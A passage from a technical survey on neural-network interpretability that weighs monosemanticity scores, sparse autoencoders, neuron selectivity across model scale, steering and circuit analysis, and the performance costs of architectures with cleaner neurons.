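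This can happen because a random network gives the same token a consistent embedding, which an SAE can learn to detect in later layers. One latent from a random network fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", although the network has no concept of a superhero or a town in Mississippi. Other latents fired on "small" or "trainers".

Heap and colleagues give a simple argument that random weights needn't destroy this information. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a list of features, most of them zero, and each column of D is one feature's direction. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives WDz. This changes the directions, but each vector is still a combination of the same few features. In small experiments, random networks with a nonlinear function even seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving or adding this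 structure matters more in transformers.

AutoInterp's scores for these latents may be accurate, since a latent that fires only on "Stark" is easy to predict. But an architecture whose units detect individual words could then score higher than one whose units represent abstract ideas, which are harder to describe. Elhage and colleagues suggested something similar to explain why SoLU's advantage seemed smaller in their 64-layer model.

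To separate the two kinds of latent, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens in its top examples. If qₜ is the share that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ qₜ log₂ qₜ

Entropy is 0 for a latent that fires on only one token and 3 for one that fires equally on eight. In trained models, it rose from layer to layer, as you would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. In random networks, it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way. The control also had high entropy, so high entropy alone isn't a good sign. Only the trained models had latents with both high entropy and high AutoInterp scores.

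Some earlier results were more favourable to the scores. Bricken and colleagues found that AutoInterp clearly distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues found relatively low scores for random versions of the smallest Pythia models, but the gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of chess models by Karvonen and colleagues, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones, and suggest that language may be different because many of its concepts correspond to rare words, whereas a chess concept such as a knight fork isn't necessarily rare.

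Heap and colleagues object to using average scores as proof of learned features, and they recommend routinely comparing against random networks. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

Their results may not carry over to ordinary neurons because, unlike the random network's own neurons, an SAE is trained to find sparse structure in that network. The control would be particularly useful for designs such as the Sparse Transformer, whose wide TopK layers resemble an SAE. Scoring each design with both trained and random weights would show how much of its advantage comes from learning.

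### Selectivity and model size

Model size can also distort a comparison, because clean and polysemantic neurons may change in opposite ways as models grow. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* using "Rosetta Neurons", which behave similarly in independently trained models. To find these neurons, they ran the same text or images through two models and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. Two neurons matched if each was the other's most strongly correlated counterpart.

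The language models had between about 100 million and 30 billion parameters, and the vision models between 80 million and 5 billion. In both, the number of Rosetta Neurons grew roughly as

number of matches = c × (number of neurons)^α

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has four times as many Rosetta Neurons, but they make up only 40% as large a share of the total. Untrained networks produced few matches and no such trend, so the matching method alone doesn't explain the growth.

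Rosetta Neurons also became more selective as models grew, while other neurons did not. For language models, Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity by whether a neuron's output weights pointed strongly towards just a few tokens. For vision models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated each neuron most strongly and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. The share of Rosetta Neurons that passed this test rose with model size, while the share of other neurons that passed fell.

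The vision test uses only the images that activate a neuron most strongly. Fewer neurons passed when the judge saw more of these images, although the gap between the two groups remained. The language measure is based on a neuron's effect on the output, so it could miss a neuron that responds to one concept but influences many tokens. Dravid and colleagues therefore treat their results as evidence of trends across groups of neurons, not as a count of monosemantic ones.

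Their explanation is that features compete for a limited number of neurons. They rank features by importance and assume that the importance of feature r is proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1. Let sᵣ measure how strongly feature r dominates the neuron that represents it best. The network then chooses the values of sᵣ to maximise

Σ r^(−β) log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making an already clean feature cleaner brings diminishing returns. The best solution is

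sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and zero for the rest. The cutoff grows in proportion to N^(1/β). If β is 2, for example, quadrupling the number of neurons only doubles the number of features above the cutoff. The other extra capacity goes towards making the most important features cleaner. The observed values of α correspond to a β of about 1.4 to 2. The model assumes that there are always more features than neurons, and Dravid and colleagues haven't shown that training leads to this solution.

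If these trends are right, the average score of a random sample can fall even as the cleanest neurons improve. Suppose 10% of a small model's neurons are Rosetta Neurons, and 60% of these are clean, compared with 30% of the others. Then 33% of all its neurons are clean. Now suppose only 4% of a larger model's neurons are Rosetta Neurons, and 80% of these are clean, compared with 25% of the others. Then only 27% of all its neurons are clean. A sample of 60 neurons, as in the SoLU ratings, would include only two or three of the larger model's Rosetta Neurons.

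Opposite trends could also cancel out, which might be why Zimmermann and colleagues found no effect of model size. But their models had at most 89 million parameters, about the size of the smallest vision models in the later study, so neither result is a direct test of the other.

The choice of test data also matters. In larger Pythia models, more of the Rosetta Neurons' strongest activations came from code and mathematics. A test using only ordinary prose would miss much of what these neurons respond to, especially in larger models.

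Comparing architectures at the same size avoids some of these problems, but the result may not hold at other sizes. Dravid and colleagues found that the number of Rosetta Neurons did not clearly grow with model size in DINOv3, although DINOv2 followed the usual pattern. They suspect this is because DINOv3's training adds constraints on its intermediate representations. A new architecture could also depart from the pattern, so designers would need to train it and its baseline at several sizes before ranking them.

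## Does a higher score predict more useful interpretability?

On current evidence, a higher score predicts some practical gains weakly and others hardly at all. Most of this evidence comes from SAE latents, not from neurons. A higher score might predict any of five gains:

- accurate descriptions of what units respond to;
- compact circuits;
- successful steering, which means changing the model's output by amplifying a unit;
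- detection of a concept from one unit or a few;
- stable units, which reappear when someone repeats the training.

AutoInterp already measures how accurate a description is, so there is little left to predict about descriptions. The other four gains need separate tests.

### Steering

If an SAE latent represents cake, adding its direction to the model's activations should make the model write about cake. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with higher AutoInterp scores are better for this. They trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each, one for each combination of five architectures, six sparsity levels and three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B).

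Each SAE's interpretability score was its average detection accuracy over 100 random latents. To steer with a latent, the researchers changed the activations x to

x + αmv

where v is the latent's direction, m is a scale such as its largest activation, and α is the strength. They tried six strengths on five instructions and tested the best one on five others. A language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it related to the instruction and whether it was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, or 0 if any of them is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0.

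Steering usually failed. The average score was between 0.13 and 0.17 for each language model, and every nonzero score is at least 1, so at least 83% of responses scored 0.

Wang and colleagues compared the two scores using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of SAE pairs that both scores rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. Across all 4,005 pairs, the correlation was 0.298, with a 95% interval of 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the higher interpretability score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

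Some of this link may come from sparsity. The detection test used 14 passages of 21 tokens for each latent, ten of them random. In the sparsest SAEs, the average latent fires on about 0.3% of tokens, so it fires on almost none of the random passages. In the densest, it fires on 5% of tokens, and if those tokens were scattered at random, about two thirds of the random passages would activate it. A judge who always answered "no" would then score roughly 67% for the sparsest SAEs and 24% for the densest. Scores are therefore hard to compare between SAEs with different levels of sparsity.

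Comparing SAEs at the same sparsity avoids this problem and comes closest to a choice between architectures:

| Active latents per token | Kendall's correlation | Pairs where the higher-scoring SAE steered better |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| About 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| About 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| About 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| About 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| About 820 | −0.05 | 48% |
| Average | 0.165 | 58% |

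The interval for the average, −0.03 to 0.36, includes zero. Only the result for the sparsest SAEs is statistically significant by itself. The pattern is still somewhat encouraging for the score, because people normally use SAEs with 20 to 200 active latents, where the correlations were highest.

Even these comparisons don't isolate the effect of architecture. Each row covers 15 SAEs, with five architectures on each of three language models. Of the 105 pairs in a row, only 30 compare two architectures on the same language model. In the other 75, a difference in either score could come from the language models. The correlation for the 30 same-model pairs could be higher or lower than the table suggests.

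If the average of 0.165 did apply to architectures, the score would be a weak guide to steering. Assuming normal distributions, 0.165 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.26. Choosing the best of five designs by AutoInterp would then improve steering by 0.30 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.16 if the design were chosen by the steering score itself. But noise in both scores lowers the measured correlation, so the underlying link may be stronger.

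The two scores can differ because AutoInterp concerns the inputs that activate a latent, while steering depends on the latent's effect on the output. A latent can respond to one clear concept but have little effect on the next word.

### Choosing latents for their effect

Wang and colleagues then looked for latents that steered better. They amplified each latent tenfold after the neutral phrase "From my experience," and measured how much this changed the log probability of the model's most likely next token. For each SAE, they tried several groups of latents that caused large changes and kept the group that steered best. Average steering scores rose to between 0.29 and 0.40.

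They report that the correlation between interpretability and steering then vanishes. They base this on a correlation of −0.069 (interval −0.20 to 0.07), which was 0.013 at matched sparsity. However, that correlation is between each SAE's original interpretability score and the percentage by which selection improved its steering, not between the selected latents' interpretability and how well they steer.

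An SAE's percentage gain from selection and its steering score after selection can rank SAEs differently. Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.10 to 0.30 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40. The second SAE steers better both before and after selection, but it gains only 100%, compared with 200% for the first. If the second also has the higher interpretability score, then higher interpretability goes with better steering but a smaller percentage gain. The result therefore shows that the interpretability score doesn't predict how much an SAE benefits from selection, but leaves open whether it still predicts steering afterwards.

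Selecting the latents that steer best would weaken the correlation anyway, because the chosen latents would differ less in how well they steer. If interpretability and steering were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.45 across all latents, the correlation among the 10% that steer best would be only about 0.20. A low correlation in a selected group is therefore poor evidence that interpretability doesn't matter in general. It does suggest that someone who can measure a latent's effect directly needs its interpretability score less.

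### Detecting and isolating concepts

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applied eight measures, covering several practical uses, to more than 200 SAEs with seven architectures. Its main finding was that better proxy scores don't reliably bring better practical performance, though this is mostly about sparsity and reconstruction error. For example, the Matryoshka architecture, which learns broad and narrow features together, reconstructed activations slightly worse than the best designs but did best on five of the eight measures at typical levels of sparsity.

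The results on dictionary size bear more directly on single-concept scores. As SAEs grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, AutoInterp scores generally rose for every architecture. But feature absorption got worse, only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs and more for the others. Feature absorption happens when a latent for a general concept stops firing on some examples because a more specific latent covers them. A latent for "starts with S" might fire on 95% of such words and miss the rest for no obvious reason, so someone using it to detect the concept would miss those words too.

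Large dictionaries can have this effect because they split broad concepts into narrow ones, which are easy to describe. Each latent may then look cleaner while the concept a person wants to find is spread over more latents. A score computed for one latent at a time can't measure this loss.

Karvonen and colleagues also measured how well SAEs separate concepts. In a test called spurious correlation removal, they trained a classifier on biased data in which, for instance, profession and gender always went together. They then turned off the latents most associated with gender and checked whether the classifier recognised professions better. Most architectures did worse on this test as their dictionaries grew.

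That test now looks unreliable. Chanin (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026) applied a version of it to SAEs trained on artificial data with known features. When the test silenced ten latents, it ranked a perfect SAE, which used the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When it silenced 500, better SAEs tended to score worse. A related test of whether concepts have separate latents also failed Chanin's checks. He didn't examine the absorption measure, so the absorption result is better evidence than the result on removing correlations.

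Sparse probing, which tests whether a classifier can detect a concept from a few latents, did better. On the artificial data, its scores correlated with how closely the latents matched the true features, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 depending on the task and the number of latents. Chanin couldn't check AutoInterp this way because artificial features have no text for a judge to read.

He also examined how well the measures agree on a real language model. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 across four very different SAEs, but 0.08 across four variants of the Matryoshka design, so a variant's rank on one measure barely predicted its rank on the others. These averages are rough because each comes from only four designs. But when Chanin trained every variant three times, only seven of 34 measures clearly distinguished differences between variants from random variation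 between runs, and AutoInterp wasn't among them. For small design changes, AutoInterp may not consistently rank the same design first, let alone predict a practical gain.

High scores also don't guarantee that SAE latents are the best tool for a task. Chanin cites Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that logistic regression detected concepts better than SAE latents did, and Wu and colleagues, who found that simple prompts steered models better. Neither method requires a unit that tracks a single concept.

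### Stability

*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger link, between monosemanticity and what it calls stability. Here, "stability" means that different combinations of units produce distinguishable activations, not that the units reappear when someone trains the SAE again.

Their measure uses a result about sparse sums. If at most K units are active at once, and no two units' directions overlap by μ or more, then each sum can come from only one combination of units, provided that

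μ ≤ 1/(2K − 1)

The limit is 0.053 with ten active units and 0.010 with 50. Real units rarely meet this condition for every input and every pair, so Hu and colleagues look for the largest share q at which it holds. At q = 0.9, they use a K that covers 90% of inputs and an overlap that covers 90% of pairs.

To measure monosemanticity, they took ten random units from each location in a model and up to ten random inputs that activated each unit. A unit's score was the largest share of its inputs that one concept could explain. The inputs weren't chosen for strong activation, so the score covers weak activations too. The chess neuron from earlier would score slightly under 0.6.

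Stability and monosemanticity had a rank correlation of 0.71 across 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE architecture. The correlation was positive in all eight settings analysed separately, ranging from 0.37 to 0.93. This is fairly consistent evidence that the two tend to rise together, although each score is based on few units.

This is weaker evidence that one causes the other. The same five architectures appear in every setting, and they differ in sparsity and training as well as stability. The formula also directly favours sparse units, because a smaller K allows more overlap. Sparsity might therefore raise both measures. A designer who wanted distinguishable units could also calculate their stability without a single-concept score.

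Whether units reappear across training runs is a separate question. Chanin cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that only about 30% of an SAE's features recur after retraining with a different random seed. Colin and colleagues' results on vision models don't suggest that more repeatable latents are easier to understand. DINOv2's latents recurred far more often than CLIP's or DINOv3's, but people found them harder to locate in images.

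Among actual neurons, however, the Rosetta Neurons that Dravid and colleagues matched across independently trained models were more selective than other neurons. That comparison was between neurons within ordinary models, so it doesn't show that an architecture with a higher average score would produce more repeatable neurons.

### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Arora and colleagues found that circuits for subject–verb agreement were about the same size whether they were made of SAE latents or ordinary neurons. If compact circuits required clean units, the SAE circuits should have been much smaller. Arora and colleagues attribute the earlier impression that neurons were far worse to two choices in how researchers made the comparison.

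One was to use the coordinates of the MLP's output in place of the neurons themselves. The other was the method for deciding which units matter. Researchers often used integrated gradients, which estimates a unit's importance by gradually changing its activation and averaging its effect. Arora and colleagues replaced this with a method called RelP. For a pair such as "The parents" and "The parent", it multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by an estimate of how strongly that neuron affects the choice between "are" and "is":

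importance = (change in activation) × (estimated effect per unit of activation)

RelP makes the estimate by treating the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers. It needs one backward pass, whereas the paper's version of integrated gradients needed ten.

They ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the resulting circuits on 40 others, using the original model with its nonlinear functions intact. To test a circuit, they replaced the activations of all other neurons with their averages and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. Circuits of about 200 neurons retained nearly all of it, and disrupting those neurons removed nearly all of it. With integrated gradients, neurons had still needed somewhat larger circuits than latents, so changing the search method closed a gap that could have been attributed to the neurons themselves.

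Another advantage of neuron circuits is that they use the model's own activations, so they have no reconstruction error. An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so the researchers allowed the leftover error to appear as a component of the SAE circuits, and that component is hard to interpret.

Arora and colleagues also studied a two-step task, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small groups of neurons for particular steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and changed the model's answer by steering them. Ordinary neurons can therefore support both circuit analysis and steering, at least when researchers choose them for their effects.

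Single-concept neurons can still be useful. Even a small circuit can be hard to understand, because someone has to work out what each of its 200 neurons contributes. On a set of sentences about parents and athletes, most of a polysemantic neuron's other meanings never come up, so an analyst can often ignore them. Single-concept neurons would help much more with compiling a complete list of what the model represents, since that requires accounting for every meaning. The agreement task is also simple, and circuits for more complicated behaviour may depend more on single-concept neurons.

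### The precedent of disentanglement

Researchers working on disentangled representations had already tried to build networks with one concept per unit. In such a representation, each coordinate tracks one factor that varies in the data, such as an object's shape, colour or position. Many expected this to help with later tasks, for example by letting a classifier learn from fewer examples.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six settings for each method, 50 random seeds and seven image datasets. They knew the factors behind every image, so they could score the models on six measures of disentanglement, which they implemented themselves.

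Those scores didn't all measure the same thing. Modularity, the closest to monosemanticity, measures whether each coordinate depends on only one factor. The mutual information gap measures whether each factor has one coordinate that carries much more information about it than any other. If two coordinates both track colour and nothing else, their modularity is perfect, but the gap for colour is close to zero. The other five scores tended to agree with one another but not with modularity.

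Models with higher scores didn't appear to need less data for later tasks. Random seeds and settings mattered more than the choice of method, so anyone who compared a single run of each method could easily have picked the wrong one. A longer follow-up, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), used eight data sets and seven scores, and again found that more disentanglement didn't necessarily reduce the data needed.

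Later work gave a more favourable result for abstract visual reasoning. Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), describes compelling evidence that disentanglement lets models learn this kind of task from fewer examples. It also warns about links between the scores and accuracy on other tasks. Some scores may partly measure how much information a representation contains, and more information would improve accuracy regardless of how the coordinates were arranged.

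The same property helped with one task and not detectably with others, so the precedent is a reason to test for each benefit separately. It can't show whether single-concept neurons help people, because the later tasks measured how easily another program could learn from a representation, and a program can combine a hundred coordinates that each mix several concepts without difficulty.

### From latents to neurons

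The SAE results apply only partly to neurons, because an SAE leaves the model unchanged. Two SAEs trained on the same layer describe the same computation differently, and either may include latents that the model doesn't use. Steering with such a latent could fail even if its description is accurate. A neuron's output weights are a direction that the model does add to the residual stream, so a neuron's score might be a better predictor of how well steering works than a latent's score.

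Latents already tend to score well, which leaves SAEs little room to differ, and a narrow range of scores weakens correlations. A published SAE for Gemma-2-2B, for example, averaged 0.84 on AutoInterp in Chanin's tests. Architectures can differ much more: the Sparse Transformer's neurons scored 0.26 higher than those of the loss-matched baseline. A difference that large might bring practical gains even if small differences between SAEs do not.

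Hu and colleagues' measure of stability transfers less well. They found that ordinary neurons had low stability, but their formula makes this almost inevitable. In a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all 14,336 neurons have a nonzero activation on every token, so the limit on overlap would be about 0.00003. Neurons would fail this test even if each responded strongly to a single concept and only faintly to everything else.

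None of these studies trained architectures with cleaner and less clean neurons and then compared how easily people could steer the resulting models or trace their circuits. Arora and colleagues' method could be used for part of that comparison, for example between the Sparse Transformer and its loss-matched baseline.

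## Do cleaner neurons cost a model performance?

Cleaner neurons can reduce performance, but the effect depends on how researchers make them cleaner and what they hold fixed in the comparison. Image classifiers quickly become less accurate when training pushes each unit to favour one class. Two later groups disagree about whether networks do better with fewer monosemantic neurons or with more, but they measure different properties. A design can also predict as well as an ordinary model but need several times as much memory.

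### Training for and against class selectivity

Researchers used to study the value of selective units by ablation, which means silencing a unit in a trained network and measuring how much performance drops. Leavitt and Morcos describe conflicting results from this work and explain two of its limitations. Silencing a unit shows what happens to a network that has learned to rely on it, but not whether the network needed to learn such a unit. If several units carry the same vital information, silencing any one of them lowers performance only slightly.

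Leavitt and Morcos instead changed the training by adding a term to the loss, −α times the average class selectivity index. They averaged the index within each layer and then across layers so that layers with many units wouldn't dominate. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks from different random seeds at each value of α and kept everything else the same, so a consistent difference in accuracy must come from the added term. The experiment is therefore causal evidence about what networks need to learn.

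They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR10, which has ten. Selectivity could fall a long way before accuracy suffered:

| Network | Usual selectivity | Reduced to | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points (51.6% to 53.6%) |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | None detected |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None detected |
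| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | About −2 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.07 | −0.5 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | About −1 point |

Raising selectivity was much more harmful. Even the smallest reward tested, an α of 0.1, significantly lowered accuracy in all three networks. ResNet20 lost 5 points of accuracy at an α of 0.7, and ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25% at an α of 5. The reward also left some of ResNet20's units permanently inactive, but an activation function that revived them barely improved accuracy.

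A network could lower the penalty by moving its selectivity into directions that don't line up with single units. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the rotation of each layer's activations that gave the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, although it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. So the penalty seems to have removed much of the selectivity rather than just moved it.

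These results are about class selectivity, which differs from monosemanticity. A unit that responds only to fur tracks one concept, but it fires for dogs, cats and bears, so its selectivity index is low. Rewarding the index would push this unit to favour one animal and become less useful for recognising the others. Consistent with this, penalising selectivity gave better results in the first three layers, which are further from the final choice of a class, than in the last three. The experiment shows that rewarding class selectivity lowers performance, but rewarding clean detectors for fur might lower it much less.

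### The case for inhibiting monosemantic neurons

Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, proposed that large models perform well partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons, and that training should reduce the number further. Part of their evidence came from silencing neurons for French in three Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The loss on French text rose less in the larger models. But the larger models might have had more neurons for French, including some that were not silenced and could still process the text.

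To find monosemantic neurons during training, they compare a neuron's current activation z with its earlier ones:

φ = (z − z̄)² / S²

where z̄ and S² are the mean and variance of the earlier activations. They call φ the Monosemantic Scale. It needs no concept labels and takes very little computation, but what it measures is how unusual an activation is. If a neuron fires at a fixed strength on a share p of inputs and is otherwise silent, φ is (1 − p)/p whenever it fires. In the earlier set of 2,000 snippets, a neuron that fired only for the 100 chess snippets would get 19. A neuron that fired for 20 snippets on each of the five topics would also get 19.

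In each batch, Wang and colleagues' method finds the neuron with the highest φ and replaces its activation with its mean. Suppose a neuron for cats has a mean activation of 1 but reaches 7 on a picture of a cat. The later layers receive 1, so they have to learn to recognise the cat from other neurons. Training then pushes this value up, because a higher value would have helped. If the replacement were computed as z − 6, where z is the neuron's original activation, raising it from 1 to 2 would mean raising z from 7 to 8, which would make the neuron respond even more strongly to cats. Wang and colleagues compute it as 8 − z, so the same change lowers z from 7 to 6. They remove the mechanism after training.

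The gains were small:

| Model and task | Ordinary training | With inhibition | With inhibition and tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, average on the GLUE language tasks | 79.6 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| Swin-T, image accuracy | 80.9% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| Swin-S, image accuracy | 83.2% | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Swin-B, image accuracy | 85.1% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| ConvGRU, rainfall forecasting error (lower is better) | 1003.4 | 1003.3 | 998.8 |

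Before tuning, two of BERT's nine scores accounted for more than three quarters of its net gain. Wang and colleagues expected larger benefits from using the method in pretraining, but this required so much computation that they tested it only on rainfall data. In that test, using the method in pretraining reduced the final error by 0.18%, compared with 0.02% when they used it only in fine-tuning.

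It is also unclear whether fewer monosemantic neurons caused these gains. In a check on Swin-B, one training step with the method lowered φ by an average of 0.013%, compared with 0.003% in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues say these changes are small because the learning rate was very low. The z − 6 version raised φ by 0.044%, as their analysis predicts, yet its image accuracies were almost as high, at 81.0%, 83.4% and 85.1%. The image gains may therefore come from something the two versions share, such as forcing later layers to work without their strongest signal.

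### The case for encouraging them

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They first questioned whether larger models have fewer monosemantic neurons. Using an estimate based on each neuron's input weights and bias, they found no consistent trend. GPT-2 models with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters scored higher than one with 355 million, but GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion, scored lower than all three. They add that comparisons are unreliable because such models differ in their training data and methods.

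Yan and colleagues then looked at how a single model changes during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In three GPT-2 models, DPO raised the same estimate in earlier layers but lowered it in later ones. The estimate needs bias terms, which Llama models lack, so for those models they measured decorrelation, which is one minus the cosine similarity between the activations for different inputs. DPO also increased decorrelation.

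Their own method, DecPO, adds a penalty to DPO:

‖zzᵀ − I‖²

where zzᵀ is the correlation matrix of the activations and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The penalty is smallest when the activations are uncorrelated. Yan and colleagues applied it to one layer at a time and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether each response met the aims of the training. The test sets covered toxicity, helping people reframe negative thoughts, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

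| Model | Average with DPO | Average with DecPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 33.6% | 43.8% | 10.3 points |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 55.8% | 64.3% | 8.4 points |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 49.2% | 53.0% | 3.8 points |

These gains are much larger than those Wang and colleagues found, but less certain than they look. All the toxicity scores are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 test prompts. With 100 prompts, Llama-2-7B's 12-point gain has a margin of error of roughly 14 points, if we treat the two sets of responses as independent. The results also depended heavily on which layer received the penalty, and the best layer differed between datasets.

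DPO tends to overfit when there are few preference pairs, and Yan and colleagues argue that the penalty produced the gains by reducing this overfitting, because it encourages the model to learn more varied features. That explanation doesn't require monosemantic neurons. An L1 penalty, which encourages sparse activations more directly, raised the average for two of the models and lowered it for the third.

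### Two different measures

A layer with four neurons and four equally common topics shows how the measures differ. In the first arrangement, each neuron tracks one topic. The second rotates each pair of neurons by 45 degrees:

| Topic | One topic per neuron | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.71, −0.71, 0, 0) |
| Baking | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) |
| Shipping | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0.71, −0.71) |
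| Tax | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) |

After the rotation, every neuron responds to two topics. The highest φ falls from 3 to 2, so Wang and colleagues' scale registers the change. But any two topics still have a cosine similarity of 0, so decorrelation is perfect in both arrangements. (Some activations are negative, as they can be at the point where Yan and colleagues measured them.)

Inhibiting neurons with a high φ and decorrelating activations could therefore both help. The two groups measured different benefits: one looked mainly at accuracy on standard tasks, and the other at how responses were judged after preference training. Neither measured how much performance a model would lose if each of its neurons tracked one concept, so a designer can't use their results to estimate that loss.

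### Splitting neurons without changing the output

DUNE leaves DINOv2's accuracy at 84.3%, because its subunits add up to the original neurons. When Bağcı and colleagues replaced the same layer's activations with SAE reconstructions, accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 84.3%. The SAE with the highest accuracy scored worse than the original neurons on all three of the study's main measures of monosemanticity.

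They also applied DUNE to two small language models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B. The activations were again unchanged. In the Gemma layer they studied most closely, the next-token predictions were also unchanged, to the precision reported. The gains in interpretability were less consistent, and some SAEs scored higher than DUNE on standard AutoInterp tests.

DUNE does make the model slower and larger. Splitting one layer of DINOv2 into eight times as many units raised the time per batch from 374 to 436 milliseconds (17%) and peak memory from 502 to 577 megabytes (15%). If all 12 layers added as much time, the model would take about three times as long to run. Finding the split for one layer also took 26 to 30 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, though Bağcı and colleagues describe their code as unoptimised. Users who don't need the subunits can run the original model.

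The unchanged accuracy doesn't show that a network trained to have cleaner neurons would perform as well as an ordinary one, because the rest of the model still receives the outputs of the same mixed neurons.

### Fixed parameters, fixed compute and fixed loss

A designer can compare a new architecture with an ordinary one in at least three ways:

- At fixed parameters, both models have the same number of weights, and the cost is any increase in loss. This matters most when memory is limited.
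- At fixed compute, both models perform the same number of operations, and the cost is again any increase in loss. This matters most when processing time is limited.
- At fixed loss, both models predict equally well, and the cost is the extra memory or compute that the new design needs.

The Sparse Transformer, with 8,192 neurons per layer, matched the loss of an ordinary model with 1,024. Each neuron has 256 input weights and 256 output weights, so the Sparse Transformer's MLP layers need eight times as many parameters. They need only about four times as many multiplications if the software skips the output weights of inactive neurons. It can't skip the input weights, because the model has to compute all 8,192 activations to find the eight largest.

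Korznikov and colleagues' formula for width and sparsity gives rough estimates for the other two counts:

| Held fixed | Sparse neurons per layer | Ordinary neurons per layer | Cost of the sparse design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1,024 | 1,024 | About 6% higher loss |
| Compute | About 2,040 | 1,024 | About 4% higher loss |
| Loss | 8,192 | 1,024 | 8 times the MLP parameters, 4 times the multiplications |

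Counting only the weights of active neurons leaves out the work of finding those neurons and leads to the opposite conclusion. By that count, the sparse design would appear to need 128 times less compute, because its eight active neurons use 4,096 weights per layer, while the ordinary model's 1,024 neurons use 524,288.

Mixture-of-experts models avoid much of that computation because the router selects a few experts before the model computes their neurons. Comparing models at fixed compute can therefore favor them, since it leaves out the memory needed to store every expert.

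A small difference in loss can also correspond to a large difference in model size, since doubling the Sparse Transformer's width lowers its loss by only 2.6%. Drops in performance are therefore clearer when stated as an equivalent model size. SoLU without LayerNorm performed like an ordinary model 30–50% smaller, so a designer would need to make it roughly 1.4 to 2 times as large to match an ordinary model of the original size.

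Changing selectivity can also lengthen training, which final accuracy doesn't measure. An ordinary ResNet18 took 35 passes through the training data to reach 95% of its best accuracy. A ResNet18 trained with moderate penalties or rewards for selectivity took up to 51.

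## What else could guide the design of interpretable architectures?

Designers could measure how small a circuit the model needs for a task instead of scoring its neurons one at a time. They could also build named concepts into the model, or choose the architecture for performance alone and decompose the trained model afterwards.

### Small circuits

At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). In an ordinary transformer, each neuron reads from and writes to every coordinate of the residual stream. In these sparse models, each neuron has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons or coordinates.

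After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could return if a later update made it large enough. They started from a dense model, with nearly all its weights in use, and usually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point, a much looser limit than the Sparse Transformer's eight neurons out of 8,192.

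The models learned from Python code, and the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks for them. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on/off switch. A node is a neuron, a channel in an attention head, or a point where a block reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over the training data. They then trained the switches to minimise

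task loss + λ × (number of nodes left on)

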